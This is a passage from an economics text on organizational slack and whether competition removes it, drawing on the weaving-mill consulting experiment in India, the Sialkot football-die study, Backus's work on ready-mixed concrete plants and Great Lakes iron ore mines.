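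Other evidence fits Cyert and March less well. Sigerstad summarizes a 1971 study by Wolf, who estimated that slack could be as much as a quarter of operating expenses but found no sign that it rose and fell with profits. Sigerstad's own study of carmakers and their suppliers found that a firm's past slack predicted its present slack much better than business conditions did. Some firms built up slack in poor conditions and others ran it down in good ones. This can be rational if, for example, a firm hires during a slump because it expects good people to be scarce later.

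These findings and those of Caves and Krepps may both be right. If managers look for savings only when results fall below a target, an ordinary dip in profits may change little, while a surge of imports forces them to find some. Slack would then last through many moderately bad years and shrink quickly in a very bad one.

### Why owners tolerate slack they know about

Owners who know that a firm has slack could cut its budget, but they may not know which budgets contain the slack. Rick Antle and Gary Eppen's 1985 paper *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* offers this as a reason why some slack might remain. It would be an exception to what Caves and Krepps jokingly call the "Law of Cash-Strewn Footpaths", by which any saving worth making would already have made somebody money.

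Suppose a project costs either $80 or $100, with equal probability, and only the manager knows which. If he gets $100 and needs $80, he spends the other $20 on things he likes, such as an easier schedule or another assistant. Asking him the cost is useless because he would always say $100. Paying him to tell the truth would cost $20, the amount he gains by lying.

The owner can therefore provide $100 and be sure that the project goes ahead, or provide $80 and get the project only when it costs $80. If the project brings in $130, providing $100 earns her $30. Providing $80 earns her $50 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $25 on average. So she provides $100, knowing that half the time $20 of it is slack.

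If revenue falls to $110, providing $100 earns her $10, while providing $80 earns her $30 half the time, or $15 on average. She therefore provides only $80. This eliminates the slack, but the project no longer goes ahead when it really costs $100, even though it would have earned $10.

| Revenue | Owner's average gain if she provides $100 | If she provides $80 | If she knew the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
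| $130 | $30 | $25 | $40 |
| $120 | $20 | $20 | $30 |
| $110 | $10 | $15 | $20 |

With revenue R, the two choices are equally good when R − 100 = ½(R − 80), which gives R = 120. The owner will therefore pay in full for a project with a reported cost of $100 only if it brings in more than $120, a return of more than 20 percent. The cost of capital is zero in this example, so a fully informed owner would accept any positive return. Antle and Eppen used the same reasoning to explain why companies often demand a higher return on investments than the market rate of interest.

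The owner is stricter if she thinks the low cost is more likely. If she puts its probability at 80 percent instead of 50, the cutoff rises from $120 to $180, and she would provide only $80 for the project that brings in $130. An industry with a reputation for padded budgets could therefore have less slack than one where overspending is rare.

A manager who cares about inspection could pay for it out of the $20 of slack without asking anyone. But the owner may then not know that slack pays for the inspections, and she could end them by accident. If revenue falls and she cuts the budget to $80, the manager has to choose between the inspector and the project.

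Better information can also remove slack without any change in competition. When revenue is $130, the owner would pay up to $10 to learn the true cost, because knowing it would raise her average gain from $30 to $40. When revenue is $110, she would pay at most $5. If a new accounting system that reveals the true cost is priced at $4, she buys it in either case, and the manager loses his slack.

### Absorbed and unabsorbed slack in company accounts

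Cyert and March's definition is hard to apply to a real firm because no one can observe the minimum that would keep each member. Researchers instead estimate slack from company accounts. They often measure absorbed slack, which is already built into staff and routines, by the value of inventory or by overhead (selling, general and administrative expenses), as Wolf did. They measure unabsorbed slack by cash and other liquid assets beyond what the firm owes in the short term. Some add a third type, potential slack, which is the firm's unused capacity to borrow.

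Each type of slack supports a costly practice differently. Cash can pay an inspector from next month until it runs out. Spare staff can inspect for as long as the firm employs them, if they have the right skills and their department agrees. The firm must repay borrowed money with interest, so borrowing is a poor way to fund a practice that never earns back its cost.

Overhead is a crude measure of absorbed slack. A furniture maker's overhead includes surplus assistants, but also the accountant it needs. It excludes slack from an easy pace in the workshop, because workshop wages count as production costs. This may partly explain why Wolf found that slack didn't follow profits. If four-fifths of overhead is necessary and the firm halves the rest, total overhead falls by only 10 percent, which is easy to miss when rents and salaries are also changing.

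A firm's cash balance can also overstate its slack. A firm with $10 million in the bank and $6 million of bills due appears to have $4 million of slack, but it has none if it has to buy $4 million of timber next month.

Slack can also move to another company. In Sigerstad's study, the carmakers' inventories fell while their suppliers' inventories rose, which he thought was more than coincidence. A carmaker that gets its suppliers to hold its spare parts looks leaner in its own accounts, but somebody still pays for those parts. Competition could therefore appear to remove slack from an industry while only moving it to firms with less bargaining power.

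Not all measured slack is wasteful. A stock of half-finished chairs between two workshops costs money, but it lets each workshop continue when the other stops. Removing the stock might save less money than the firm would lose through delays and extra coordination.

### Whether slack helps or harms a firm

Slack is easier to keep if it doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage. Researchers have studied this mostly by looking at innovation. Suzuki lists studies that link slack to more innovation or risk-taking, others that link it to less, and some in which its effect depends on how managers choose to use it.

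In 1996, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati proposed, as a compromise, that innovation first rises with slack and then falls, in an inverted U. A firm with no slack lacks the resources to experiment, while one with a great deal grows complacent and stops taking risks. The proposal seems sensible, and several later studies support it.

Suzuki objects that combining a positive and a negative effect could just as well produce an ordinary U, with innovation highest at the two ends. Some researchers have argued for a U for risk-taking. Suzuki also complains that supporters of the inverted U don't explain how to find the best amount of slack. Without that, a manager can't tell whether a firm has too much slack or too little.

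The usual statistical test also has a weakness. Researchers add the square of slack to their equation and look for a negative coefficient. Suppose the fitted score for innovation is 5 + 0.4s − 0.01s², where s is slack as a percentage of sales. The score peaks at s = 20. If hardly any firm in the sample has slack above 15 percent, the data show only that additional slack helps less and less, and the predicted decline above 20 percent is a guess.

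Suzuki suggests that slack affects two kinds of innovation differently. Firms with plenty of slack feel less need to improve their existing products, because they rarely miss their targets, but they can afford to explore ideas whose benefits are distant and uncertain. He doesn't test this. If he is right, slack would favor practices whose benefits are slow to appear, but it would also weaken the everyday search for savings that might have paid for them.

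Profit is a more direct test than innovation. Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund, in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments*, followed 951 new manufacturing firms over nine years. They studied financial slack, which is unabsorbed, and controlled for the other types. Its relationship with performance was most positive in stable industries with little growth. Financial slack also helped in growing, fast-changing markets, where it might be expected to be most useful because there are many opportunities to seize.

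Bradley and colleagues explain this by the scarcity of outside money. Venture investors prefer fast-changing markets, so a new firm in a slow-changing industry has to pay for its own experiments. It also has to create its own opportunities, since few arise in the market. This is plausible, but profits also add to a firm's cash, so part of the relationship may exist because good performance creates slack.

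Even if cash makes these firms more profitable, they may not keep that advantage if they spend the cash on a costly practice. According to Bradley and colleagues, slack raises profit because firms use it to develop products or processes that earn money. A furniture maker that spends $1 million of its reserve on inspections has $1 million less for a new product. If the inspections save only $600,000 in returns and repairs, they cost the firm $400,000 plus whatever the new product would have earned. Those lost earnings never appear in the accounts, and they may be large for a young firm that can't borrow.

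## Indian weaving mills: an experiment on unused improvements

The ILO's advisers showed managers large savings, but they had no similar factories for comparison, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. In 2008 a team of economists began an experiment in cotton-weaving mills near Mumbai. They hired an international consulting firm and randomly chose which mills would get its full help, leaving the rest as a comparison group. In *Does management matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues reported that the new practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year.

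### What the consultants changed

The experiment covered 17 firms with 28 plants between them. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018), a draft follow-up paper on the mills, reports that the firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales, which made them large by Indian standards. In each firm the directors all came from one family and the managing director was the largest shareholder, so waste cost the people in charge their own money.

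The consultants recommended 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining the looms regularly, tracking yarn stocks and holding daily quality meetings. The mills already collected much of the information they needed. Before the experiment, 93 percent of the treated plants recorded quality defects, but only 29 percent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

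Treated and control plants both got a month of diagnosis, which ended with detailed recommendations. The consultants then spent four more months in the treated plants helping managers carry these out. The treated plants raised their use of the 38 practices by about 38 percentage points, and the control plants, which had only the recommendations, raised theirs by 12. Average use did not change in more than 100 other plants in the area.

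### What the mills gained

Output in the treated plants rose by 9.4 percent relative to the control plants, because looms stood idle less often and less cloth was scrapped. The plants also needed less labor to mend faulty cloth. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogs experiments on innovation policy, reports that defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. TFP rose by 16.6 percent, which implies that inputs fell by about 6 percent, since 1.094/0.938 is about 1.166.

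Bloom and colleagues estimated that these changes added $325,000 a year to each plant's profit. The consultants would have charged about $250,000 at market rates, so one year's gain was 130 percent of the fee. The average plant sold about $4.5 million of cloth a year (17 firms' sales divided among 28 plants), so the gain was roughly 7 percent of sales. A mill that recovered this much could have paid for a practice costing 5 percent of sales and still been better off than before.

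The profit figure is an estimate of what the physical improvements were worth and doesn't come from the mills' accounts. The comparison probably also understates the full effect of the advice, because the control plants also received a month of advice.

With only 17 firms, one exceptional owner could noticeably change the average. The economists addressed this partly with permutation tests, which consider the other ways the firms could have been randomly divided and count how often a difference at least as large would appear if the treatment did nothing. These tests reduce the risk of mistaking chance for an effect, but they don't show that 17 firms near Mumbai are typical of other industries or countries.

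### Why the owners had not done it already

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main barrier to adoption was a lack of information. According to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, owners hadn't heard of the rarer practices and doubted that the common ones would be profitable.

Advice alone was not enough, since the control plants received the recommendations and ignored most of them. Many directors of treated firms were skeptical too. The consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory, and the directors extended them after seeing results. The owners seem to have lacked evidence from their own factories more than they lacked advice.

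Their doubts could keep them from ever getting that evidence. Suppose an owner thinks hiring the consultants will bring in either $325,000 a year for three years or nothing. (One leading consulting firm expected such changes to last three years.) The possible gain is $975,000 and the fee is $250,000, so hiring them pays on average only if the chance of success is above about 26 percent. An owner who puts it at 20 percent won't hire them, so he never sees in his own mill whether the changes would have worked.

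Better-run mills did not take over the business of the others, and Bloom (2011), in a policy brief also titled *Does Management Matter?*, explains why. Indian courts were so overloaded that owners had little hope of getting a dishonest manager prosecuted for fraud, which made them wary of giving outsiders much power. A firm could therefore grow only as far as the family could supervise it. One of the treated firms was closing down in 2017 because its owner had died without close male relatives, and his widow was selling the site for housing. As in Leibenstein's model, high-cost firms could survive because efficient ones had trouble growing.

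Foreign mills couldn't easily take the business either. India restricted foreign ownership and charged a 50 percent tariff on Chinese imports. Cloth that arrived at the port for $1 had to sell for at least $1.50, so an Indian mill could survive with costs almost 50 percent higher than a Chinese rival's. Raising productivity by 16.6 percent lowers unit cost by about 14 percent, well within that margin. Bloom argued that more competition would force the mills to catch up, which is plausible, but the experiment varied only the advice and didn't test how they would respond to a lower tariff.

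### Nine years later

The economists returned in January 2017 with the same consulting firm and found all 17 firms, including the one that was closing. They scored the plants again on the 38 practices.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | Before the experiment | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Other plants of treated firms | not given | 43% | 47% |

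The treated plants had lost 40 percent of their gain and the control plants about two-thirds of theirs. In the published version of the follow-up, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) summarize these losses by saying that the plants dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The economists and the consultants had expected larger losses. The control plants may have lost more because the practices support each other. For example, a mill can't manage its yarn stocks scientifically unless it also records every purchase and use of yarn. The difference could also be chance, since there were so few plants.

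Plants were more likely to drop a practice if few other firms used it, if the plant manager had changed, or if the directors had become busier. A change of manager doesn't alter how profitable a practice can be, so a profitable practice can lapse without pressure from competitors because the person who insisted on it has left.

By 2017, the treated firms' other plants, where the consultants had not worked, had caught up with the treated plants in using the practices. Rival firms copied little, although Leibenstein's model assumes that firms respond when their competitors' costs fall.

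Bloom and colleagues had no budget to measure profits or TFP in the follow-up, so they estimated labor productivity from the number of looms per worker. It was 35 percent higher in the treated firms than in the control firms. The original practices may not explain the whole difference, because the treated firms had since bought more consulting and improved their marketing. The control firms had nevertheless stayed in business.

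### A cheaper way to cut footballs

Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues gave some football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a tool that would lower their costs, and found that most didn't use it (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). Tariffs can't explain this, because Sialkot's football makers sell nearly everything abroad, in markets that appear quite competitive, and earn margins of about 8 percent.

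A standard football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Workers cut them from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, leave gaps when laid side by side, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent of the sheets they used for pentagons. The researchers paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but he failed. One of the researchers then noticed a better layout in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect designed a die that yields 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of about 250.

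At the median firm, the new die lowered the material cost of a pentagon by 6.76 percent. Pentagons account for about a third of the material, and the material for about 45 percent of a ball's cost, so the saving is

0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45 = 0.01, or 1 percent of total cost.

Cutters have to place the new die more carefully. Atkin and colleagues cautiously assumed that cutting pentagons would take twice as long, but cutters' wages are such a small part of the cost that paying for the extra time would raise it by only 0.15 percent. The median firm could recover the full cost of switching in 43 days.

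In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms and demonstrated it. Fifteen months later, only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it. Of the 18 firms that explained why they weren't using it, ten said the main reason was that the cutters were unwilling to use it.

Over 90 percent of the firms paid cutters a fixed amount per ball, so a slower die meant lower earnings. In later tests, cutters took 27 percent longer to cut a sheet with it. A cutter would lose about 5 percent of his earnings, allowing for the extra pentagons and assuming that pentagons take a third of the cutting time. An owner could have compensated him for about 0.02 percent of the cost of a ball, a tiny fraction of the saving. Only one firm reported changing wages because of the die.

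Some cutters misled the owners instead. At one firm, a cutter got 279 pentagons from a sheet and told the researchers privately that the die gave him 10 to 12 more than before. When the owner asked, he said it was "only 2 to 4 extra panels."

Atkin and colleagues built a model to explain why owners listen to cutters who have a reason to mislead them. In the model, a new die may be useless, save material but slow the work, or speed the work up. Owner and cutter both want to reject a useless die and adopt a faster one, so the cutter's advice is worth following unless the die saves material but slows the work. An owner may think such dies are rare. In the 1990s the same industry adopted a die that cut two pentagons at once and let cutters work faster. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it.

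In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms that were still active into two groups. At each firm in one group, they offered a cutter $150 and a printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could work well with the new die. Five of the 13 firms in this group that weren't yet using the die adopted it within six months. In the other group, which got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration, none of the 13 non-users did. If the payments had made no difference, the chance that all five adopters would be in the first group was about 2 percent.

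The payments seem more likely to have worked by giving cutters a reason to show what the die could do than by covering a cost that had put the owners off. $270 is less than the die would save the median firm in a month, which is $413. If a hidden cost was large enough to outweigh years of those savings, an extra $270 would rarely have changed an owner's mind.

### Whether the waste was real

Stigler might have attributed the gains in India to an unmeasured input. Better owners or workers are an unlikely explanation, because the mills that got the consultants were chosen at random. The missing input could be the consultants' knowledge, but then the mills had not bought an input that would have paid for itself within a year.

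The estimated profit leaves out the owners' time and trouble, which evidently mattered, since busy directors dropped practices. But the treated firms also introduced the practices at their other plants without the consultants, and were still using them years later. The owners knew how much trouble the practices caused, and would hardly have done this unless they found the practices worthwhile.

The trials don't fully support Leibenstein either. By 1978 he denied that X-inefficiency came from a lack of information, which is Bloom and colleagues' main explanation for the mills. His argument about incomplete labor contracts fits Sialkot better, but the cutters there were sensibly protecting their earnings, not following a habit. The owners also had a reason to leave wages alone. Six of the 18 who explained why they hadn't tied pay to the die said that workers would expect more such payments.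 The researchers' one-time payment let the owners avoid this real cost.

Neither trial shows how much waste of this kind exists in richer countries. American plants also differ widely in productivity, but some of those differences may have causes that no consultant could remove. The largest gains came from mills protected by a tariff and operating under courts that made it hard to delegate. In Sialkot, where firms compete for foreign customers, the unused saving was about 1 percent of cost.

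Almost all of the Sialkot firms wasted the same material, so none of them fell behind its neighbors. A firm is in a weaker position when it is the only one paying for a costly practice. The Indian control firms come closer to that case, because they survived for years beside better-run rivals. But the area had more than 100 other plants, so the treated firms were probably too few to push down the price of cloth. If most of the industry had improved, the control firms might not have survived.

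## American concrete plants: how competition raises productivity

A tariff and slow courts sheltered India's weaving mills, but American plants within a single industry also differ widely in how much they make from the same inputs. *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (Syverson 2004) reports that, in the average industry, total factor productivity at the 90th percentile plant was 1.92 times that at the 10th. In an industry one standard deviation above that average, the ratio was about 2.3.

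The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) and the Census Bureau now publish official figures on productivity differences between plants in 86 manufacturing industries, covering 1987 to 2021. In 2021 the mean gap in the natural log of total factor productivity between plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 0.532. Since e^0.532 is about 1.70, the more productive plant made about 70 percent more from the same measured inputs.

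| Mean gap in log TFP, 75th to 25th percentile | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant counts equally | 0.462 (ratio 1.59) | 0.532 (ratio 1.70) |
| Plants count in proportion to their inputs | 0.457 (ratio 1.58) | 0.489 (ratio 1.63) |

The gap grew less when large plants were given more weight, so much of the increase was probably among small ones. The ratio also differed by industry in 2021, at 1.80 for drinks makers and 1.31 for makers of vehicle bodies and trailers.

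Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used the same official data in *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity* and put the average ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile at nearly 2.9. The 86 official industries are broader than the ones Syverson used, and a broad industry contains more kinds of plant, so a ratio higher than his 1.92 doesn't mean that dispersion has risen sharply.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025) added data on 27 retail industries in September 2025, at five-year intervals from 1987 to 2017. The data cover only sales per hour worked, not TFP. *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024) reports that the store at the 75th percentile has about 2.5 times the sales per hour of the store at the 25th. The ratio for output per hour in manufacturing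 is about 2.6. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025), from the same team, finds that the gap between the least productive stores and those in the middle grew. When stores are weighted by employment, however, dispersion within the middle of the distribution fell, as more business moved to chain stores of similar productivity.

### Why a productivity gap is not all waste

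If two plants pay the same input prices, a TFP ratio of 1.70 means that the less productive plant's unit costs are 70 percent higher. An ordinary American plant probably doesn't waste that much, and measured productivity also differs for several other reasons.

The official series measures output by revenue, so prices affect it. Suppose two factories each make 100 chairs from the same inputs, but one has no rival nearby and charges $110 a chair instead of $100. The factory without a rival appears 10 percent more productive. Prices can also hide a real difference. If one factory makes 120 chairs and sells them for $90 each, while the other makes 100 and sells them for $100, the first has only 8 percent more revenue. Efficient producers tend to charge less, and Syverson reports that physical output per unit of input varies even more between plants than revenue does. But counting chairs ignores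 quality, and a higher price sometimes reflects a better chair.

Data on inputs are incomplete too. An hour of work counts the same whether an engineer or a trainee does it, and a machine's book value is a poor guide to how much use a plant gets from it. Blackwood and colleagues examined the possible role of workers' skills by linking plants' productivity to their workers' occupations. They calculated what each plant's average wage would be if every worker earned the national average for their occupation. Adjusting hours of work by this wage alone hardly changed the spread of TFP. When they allowed the relationship with productivity to vary by industry and to be stronger at the extremes, differences in occupations, tasks and skills accounted for a substantial portion of the spread. The analysis doesn't establish causation, since plants that are already productive may be better able to afford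 engineers.

These figures therefore don't measure slack, but even a small part of the gap would be large compared with the cost of many practices. If prices, skills and errors accounted for nine-tenths of the log gap of 0.532, the plant at the 25th percentile would still have unit costs about 5.5 percent higher than the plant at the 75th, while the furniture maker's inspector adds only 3 percent.

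### Why concrete is a good test

Studying ready-mixed concrete avoids some of these problems. A plant mixes cement, water, gravel and chemical additives, then trucks the concrete to building sites. The concrete begins to harden as soon as the truck is loaded, so plants mostly serve sites nearby. The United States therefore has hundreds of separate concrete markets, some with many plants and some with very few. Backus used them to find out whether competition makes plants more productive or only closes the unproductive ones.

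Concrete varies little from plant to plant, and the manufacturing censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992 recorded output in cubic yards. Competition tends to lower prices, so if the censuses had recorded only revenue, a plant that cut its price by 5 percent to match a new rival would have appeared to become about 5 percent less productive.

The industry also had high turnover. About a third of the plants in one census had disappeared by the next, five years later, so competition had plenty of opportunity to drive out the less productive ones.

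Backus divided the country into 348 areas, based mainly on where people commute to work. He dropped the largest tenth by land area, because plants at opposite ends of a vast rural area hardly compete. This left about 7,400 observations of plants in about 300 areas, with an average of 14 plants in each. Productivity varied a good deal, even though the product is uniform. A plant one standard deviation above the average made 31 percent more concrete from the same inputs.

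### Comparing crowded and empty markets

Backus measured competition mainly by the number of concrete plants per square mile. Comparing productivity in areas with many plants and areas with few could understate the benefit of competition, because a very efficient plant may discourage others from opening nearby. Some of the most productive plants would then have few rivals.

Backus therefore used only the differences in density that came from demand for construction. An area that issues more building permits, or whose local governments spend more on roads, can support more concrete plants. Concrete is a small part of most construction budgets, so an efficient concrete plant is unlikely to be the reason an area builds more. Backus used all building permits, permits for single-family houses, and road spending, each per square mile, as instruments, which are variables that change competition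 but should affect productivity in no other way.

The coefficient on the logarithm of density was 0.0350 in the simple comparison and 0.0468 with the instruments. An increase is what one would expect if efficient plants keep rivals away. The larger coefficient implies that productivity rises by about 3.3 percent when density doubles, since 2^0.0468 is about 1.033.

The main worry is that construction might raise productivity directly. Busy plants may leave their trucks idle less often, and customers who are close together need shorter trips. Backus tested whether his three instruments gave conflicting estimates, and they didn't. But this is less reassuring than he suggests, because all three measure building activity. A direct effect of building activity on productivity could bias all three estimates in the same direction, so they would still be similar.

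His other checks are more useful. Plants with more output seemed more productive until he accounted for competition, so economies of scale don't explain the result. Plants that run their equipment harder probably use more energy relative to it, but plants in crowded areas didn't use significantly more. He found no sign that shorter distances explained the result, but he couldn't rule that out.

### Correcting for plants that closed

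The 3.3 percent rise could still come from treatment or selection, because a census covers only open plants. If the worst plants in crowded areas close, average productivity there rises even if none of the remaining plants has improved.

Backus separated treatment from selection with a model of how owners decide to close. In the model, a plant finds out how productive it is, operates for a period, and only then closes or stays open. Its owner makes that decision without knowing how productivity will change next. Take two plants with the same underlying productivity at one census, one in a crowded area and one in an empty area. If both stay open, chance should change their underlying productivity by the same amount on average. If the plant in the crowded area is nevertheless more productive at the next census, the difference must come from competition itself. The equation is

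log TFP = year effect + b × log density + g(underlying productivity at the last census) + chance,

where b is the treatment effect. Underlying productivity is what remains of a plant's log TFP after subtracting the year effect and b × log density. The function g describes how it tends to persist, and Backus let its shape be flexible.

After estimating b, he subtracted b × log density from each plant's log TFP and checked whether the remainder was still higher in crowded areas. If it was, there had been selection, meaning that crowded areas had kept plants that were better to begin with.

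| | Coefficient on log density | Standard error | Effect of doubling density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.0456 | 0.0090 | 3.2% |
| Selection | 0.0046 | 0.0030 | 0.3% |

(Backus's text gives 4.56 and 0.46 percent for a doubling, but doubling a number raises its natural logarithm by only 0.69, not 1. The logarithms must be natural, since the average log density is about −6. In logarithms to base 10, that would mean one concrete plant per million square miles.)

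The selection effect is not statistically different from zero. Even at the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.0105, it would be less than a quarter of the treatment effect. Results were similar when competition was measured by the number of firms instead of plants, or by an index that accounts for market shares.

These estimates depend on the model's assumption that nothing owners do changes how a plant's underlying productivity develops. This rules out an owner who spends several years improving the plant, which is a weakness in a study of whether plants improve. Owners may also foresee which plants will do badly. If those in crowded areas are quicker to close such plants, the survivors there will do better than their past productivity would predict, and the model will count this selection as treatment.

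### Testing the best plants and the flow of customers

Backus also ran a test that depends less on the model. If competition works only by closing weak plants, it should raise the bottom of the productivity distribution much more than the top. In an area with four plants that make 80, 90, 100 and 110 yards of concrete from the same inputs, closing the worst one raises the minimum to 90 but leaves the maximum at 110.

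He therefore estimated the effect of density separately at each decile of productivity within an area. He had to correct for the number of plants, because the best of 30 tends to be more productive than the best of five even if competition has no effect.

| Decile of productivity within the area | Effect of doubling density |
|---|---|
| 1st (least productive) | 3.8% |
| 3rd | 3.4% |
| 5th | 3.0% |
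| 7th | 3.1% |
| 9th (most productive) | 4.0% |

The effect declines over the lower half of the distribution, as it would with some selection. It is largest at the 9th decile, though the differences between deciles may be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of up to 1 percentage point. But selection alone can't explain why the effect doesn't fade toward zero at the top, among plants that are in little danger of closing.

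Competition could also raise an area's productivity by moving customers to better plants, even if none close. Suppose one plant makes 100 cubic yards and another makes 120 from the same inputs. With equal market shares, their average productivity is 110. If the better plant has three-quarters of the market, the average weighted by sales is 115. Backus found no significant evidence that the gap between the weighted and simple averages was larger in crowded areas. In theories of selection, weak plants usually lose customers before they close, so this result also makes strong selection less likely.

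### What the plants did differently

Backus has less evidence on how the plants became more productive. Those in crowded areas earned a larger share of their revenue from ready-mixed concrete. They also used less labor relative to capital, and more hours of non-production staff relative to production workers. He takes this last result as a sign of more management. Managers with rivals nearby may find it easier to tell whether their plant is doing badly, and may then dismiss workers they don't need or let less concrete harden in the drums. This is plausible, but he found no further support for it in a survey of management practices.

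Specialization is another possible explanation for higher productivity, and it has little to do with slack. A plant surrounded by building sites may have enough concrete customers to drop its other products, and it could then become better at making concrete even if nobody had been idle before.

The staffing result may also have a simpler cause. According to Blackwood and colleagues, the Census Bureau's annual manufacturing survey counts both inspectors and the drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete as production workers. If the censuses that Backus used did the same, shorter trips in crowded areas would reduce production hours, and managers' share of hours would rise without any increase in management. Inspectors would also be in the group whose hours fell relative to the others, so Backus's figures would not show that competition spares them.

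### Syverson's account of the same industry

In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson had earlier studied concrete plants on the assumption that competition works through selection. Each plant in his model has a fixed level of productivity. An inefficient plant keeps its customers if better plants are too far away to serve them, but when plants are close together, customers can switch easily and inefficient plants can't operate at a profit. The model predicts that areas with dense demand will have higher minimum and average productivity and less dispersion, and Syverson found all three in the data.

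Treatment could produce the same pattern, though. If the fear of bankruptcy makes the worst plants improve the most, minimum productivity rises and the spread narrows even if no plant closes. Syverson acknowledged this in a footnote that Backus quotes, writing that both mechanisms are "likely to play a role in reality" and that measuring their relative size was beyond the scope of his article.

Syverson's and Backus's results aren't fully consistent. In Backus's estimates, density raises the productivity of the best and worst plants by about the same percentage, so dispersion should hardly narrow. Their different measures of demand may explain some of the inconsistency. Syverson used construction employment, which Backus left out of his main estimates because it consistently failed his tests. Backus suspected that it was related to local wages, which could distort the measurement of inputs.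 Backus has the stronger evidence on whether plants improve or close, because he estimated both effects while Syverson's model allowed for only one.

### Inefficient plants can survive while their slack shrinks

The slack argument relies on firms having survived for years with high costs. Backus's results suggest that this survival is not enough to support the argument, because competition can remove a firm's slack without driving it out of business.

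Suppose a concrete plant has a unit cost of $100 a yard, and a competitor that is one standard deviation more productive has a unit cost of $76. If the density of plants doubles and both respond as Backus's estimate predicts, their costs fall to about $97 and $74. The less efficient plant is still open and still far behind, but it has cut $3 a yard, which is what it would spend on an inspector who adds 3 percent to its costs. A count of the surviving plants would show no change, even if every one of them had dismissed its inspector.

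Backus's data don't show what the plants cut, so it is unclear whether an inspector's job would be among the cuts. The $3 saving could come from less wasted concrete or idle time. Cyert and March would have expected the inspector's job to be at risk early, because the value of inspections is hard to calculate.

The weak selection effect is more favorable to a costly practice. Backus cites earlier studies of the industry in which less productive plants were more likely to close, but he found that extra competition did little to strengthen this tendency. An owner who was determined to keep the inspector, and could bear the lower profit, might therefore have kept the plant open whether it had many competitors or few.

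The treatment effect is also small compared with the differences between plants. Backus estimates that moving from an area one standard deviation below the average density to one that is one standard deviation above it, with about 5.5 times as many plants per square mile, raises productivity by about 8 percent. A plant whose productivity is one standard deviation above the average is 31 percent more productive than the average plant. Competition leaves most of the slack in place if slack accounts for much of that 31 percent, but it could remove a large share of the slack if most of the difference comes from better sites and workers.

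### Whether other industries are like concrete

Concrete plants are protected from distant rivals, who can't deliver to their customers. Most manufacturers lack this protection. Where goods are cheap to ship, one very efficient firm could take business from inefficient ones nationwide, and selection might matter much more. Backus's data also end in 1992, and almost all of his evidence comes from comparing different places. When he looked only at changes in the same plants over time, the coefficient was 0.0625 with a standard error of 0.0849, which is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

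Studies that Backus cites suggest that the balance varies between selection, where output shifts toward more productive plants, and treatment, where competition makes existing plants more productive. Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes found that selection was an important source of productivity growth in the American telecommunications equipment industry after the breakup of AT&T. In Europe, competition from China led firms to upgrade their technology, which is closer to treatment. Iron ore miners changed their work rules when foreign ore threatened them.

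Store openings and closures clearly mattered in retail, a more recent case. Smith and colleagues divided the growth of sales per hour among stores that stayed open, opened or closed.

| | 1987–1997 | 1997–2007 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in sales per hour, per year | 1.8% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Share from stores open throughout | 20% | 42% | 43% |
| Share from new stores | 53% | 44% | 18% |
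| Share from closures | 27% | 14% | 39% |

In the first two decades, most of the contribution of new stores came from chains opening more branches. The independent single stores that closed were 29 to 36 percent less productive than those that stayed open. A small shop with high costs was therefore at real risk of closing within ten years, although many survived. In 2017, independent single stores still made up more than half of the most productive fifth of stores.

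Backus warns against using this kind of breakdown to separate treatment (the first share in the table) from selection (the other two). Competition may also have improved the stores that later closed, and new stores may be efficient because their owners expect strong rivals. The stores that stayed open are a selected group too, since some of those whose productivity fell have closed. Smith and colleagues also didn't compare stores with many rivals to stores with few, so their figures don't show how many of the closures competition caused.

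## Great Lakes iron ore mines: work rules under foreign competition

In *What Determines Productivity?*, the economist James Schmitz (2005) reports that American and Canadian iron ore mines doubled their labor productivity within a few years of facing foreign competition. He attributes most of the gain to changes in work rules. Backus could estimate how much competition raised the productivity of concrete plants, but he had little evidence of what the plants had changed. Schmitz had much more evidence, including union contracts, arbitration records and the hours worked at each Minnesota mine.

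### Protection by distance

Mines in northern Minnesota and on Michigan's Upper Peninsula sold almost all their ore to steelmakers around the Great Lakes. Ore is heavy and cheap, often selling for as little as $10 a ton at the mine, so shipping makes up much of what a steelmaker pays. The cost of shipping kept foreign ore out of the region for nearly a century.

Brazil, the main exporter around the Atlantic, sold much of its ore in Europe. Sending a ton to Chicago instead would have paid only if the Chicago price was higher than

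European price + shipping cost to Chicago − shipping cost to Europe.

According to Canadian government figures for 1994, Brazilian pellets (small balls of concentrated ore) sold in Europe for $38.03 a ton, and shipping them from Brazil cost $24.35 a ton to Chicago and $6.50 to Europe. At those prices, the Great Lakes mines could have charged up to $55.88 a ton in Chicago, 47 percent more than the European price, before Brazilian sellers could earn more there than in Europe.

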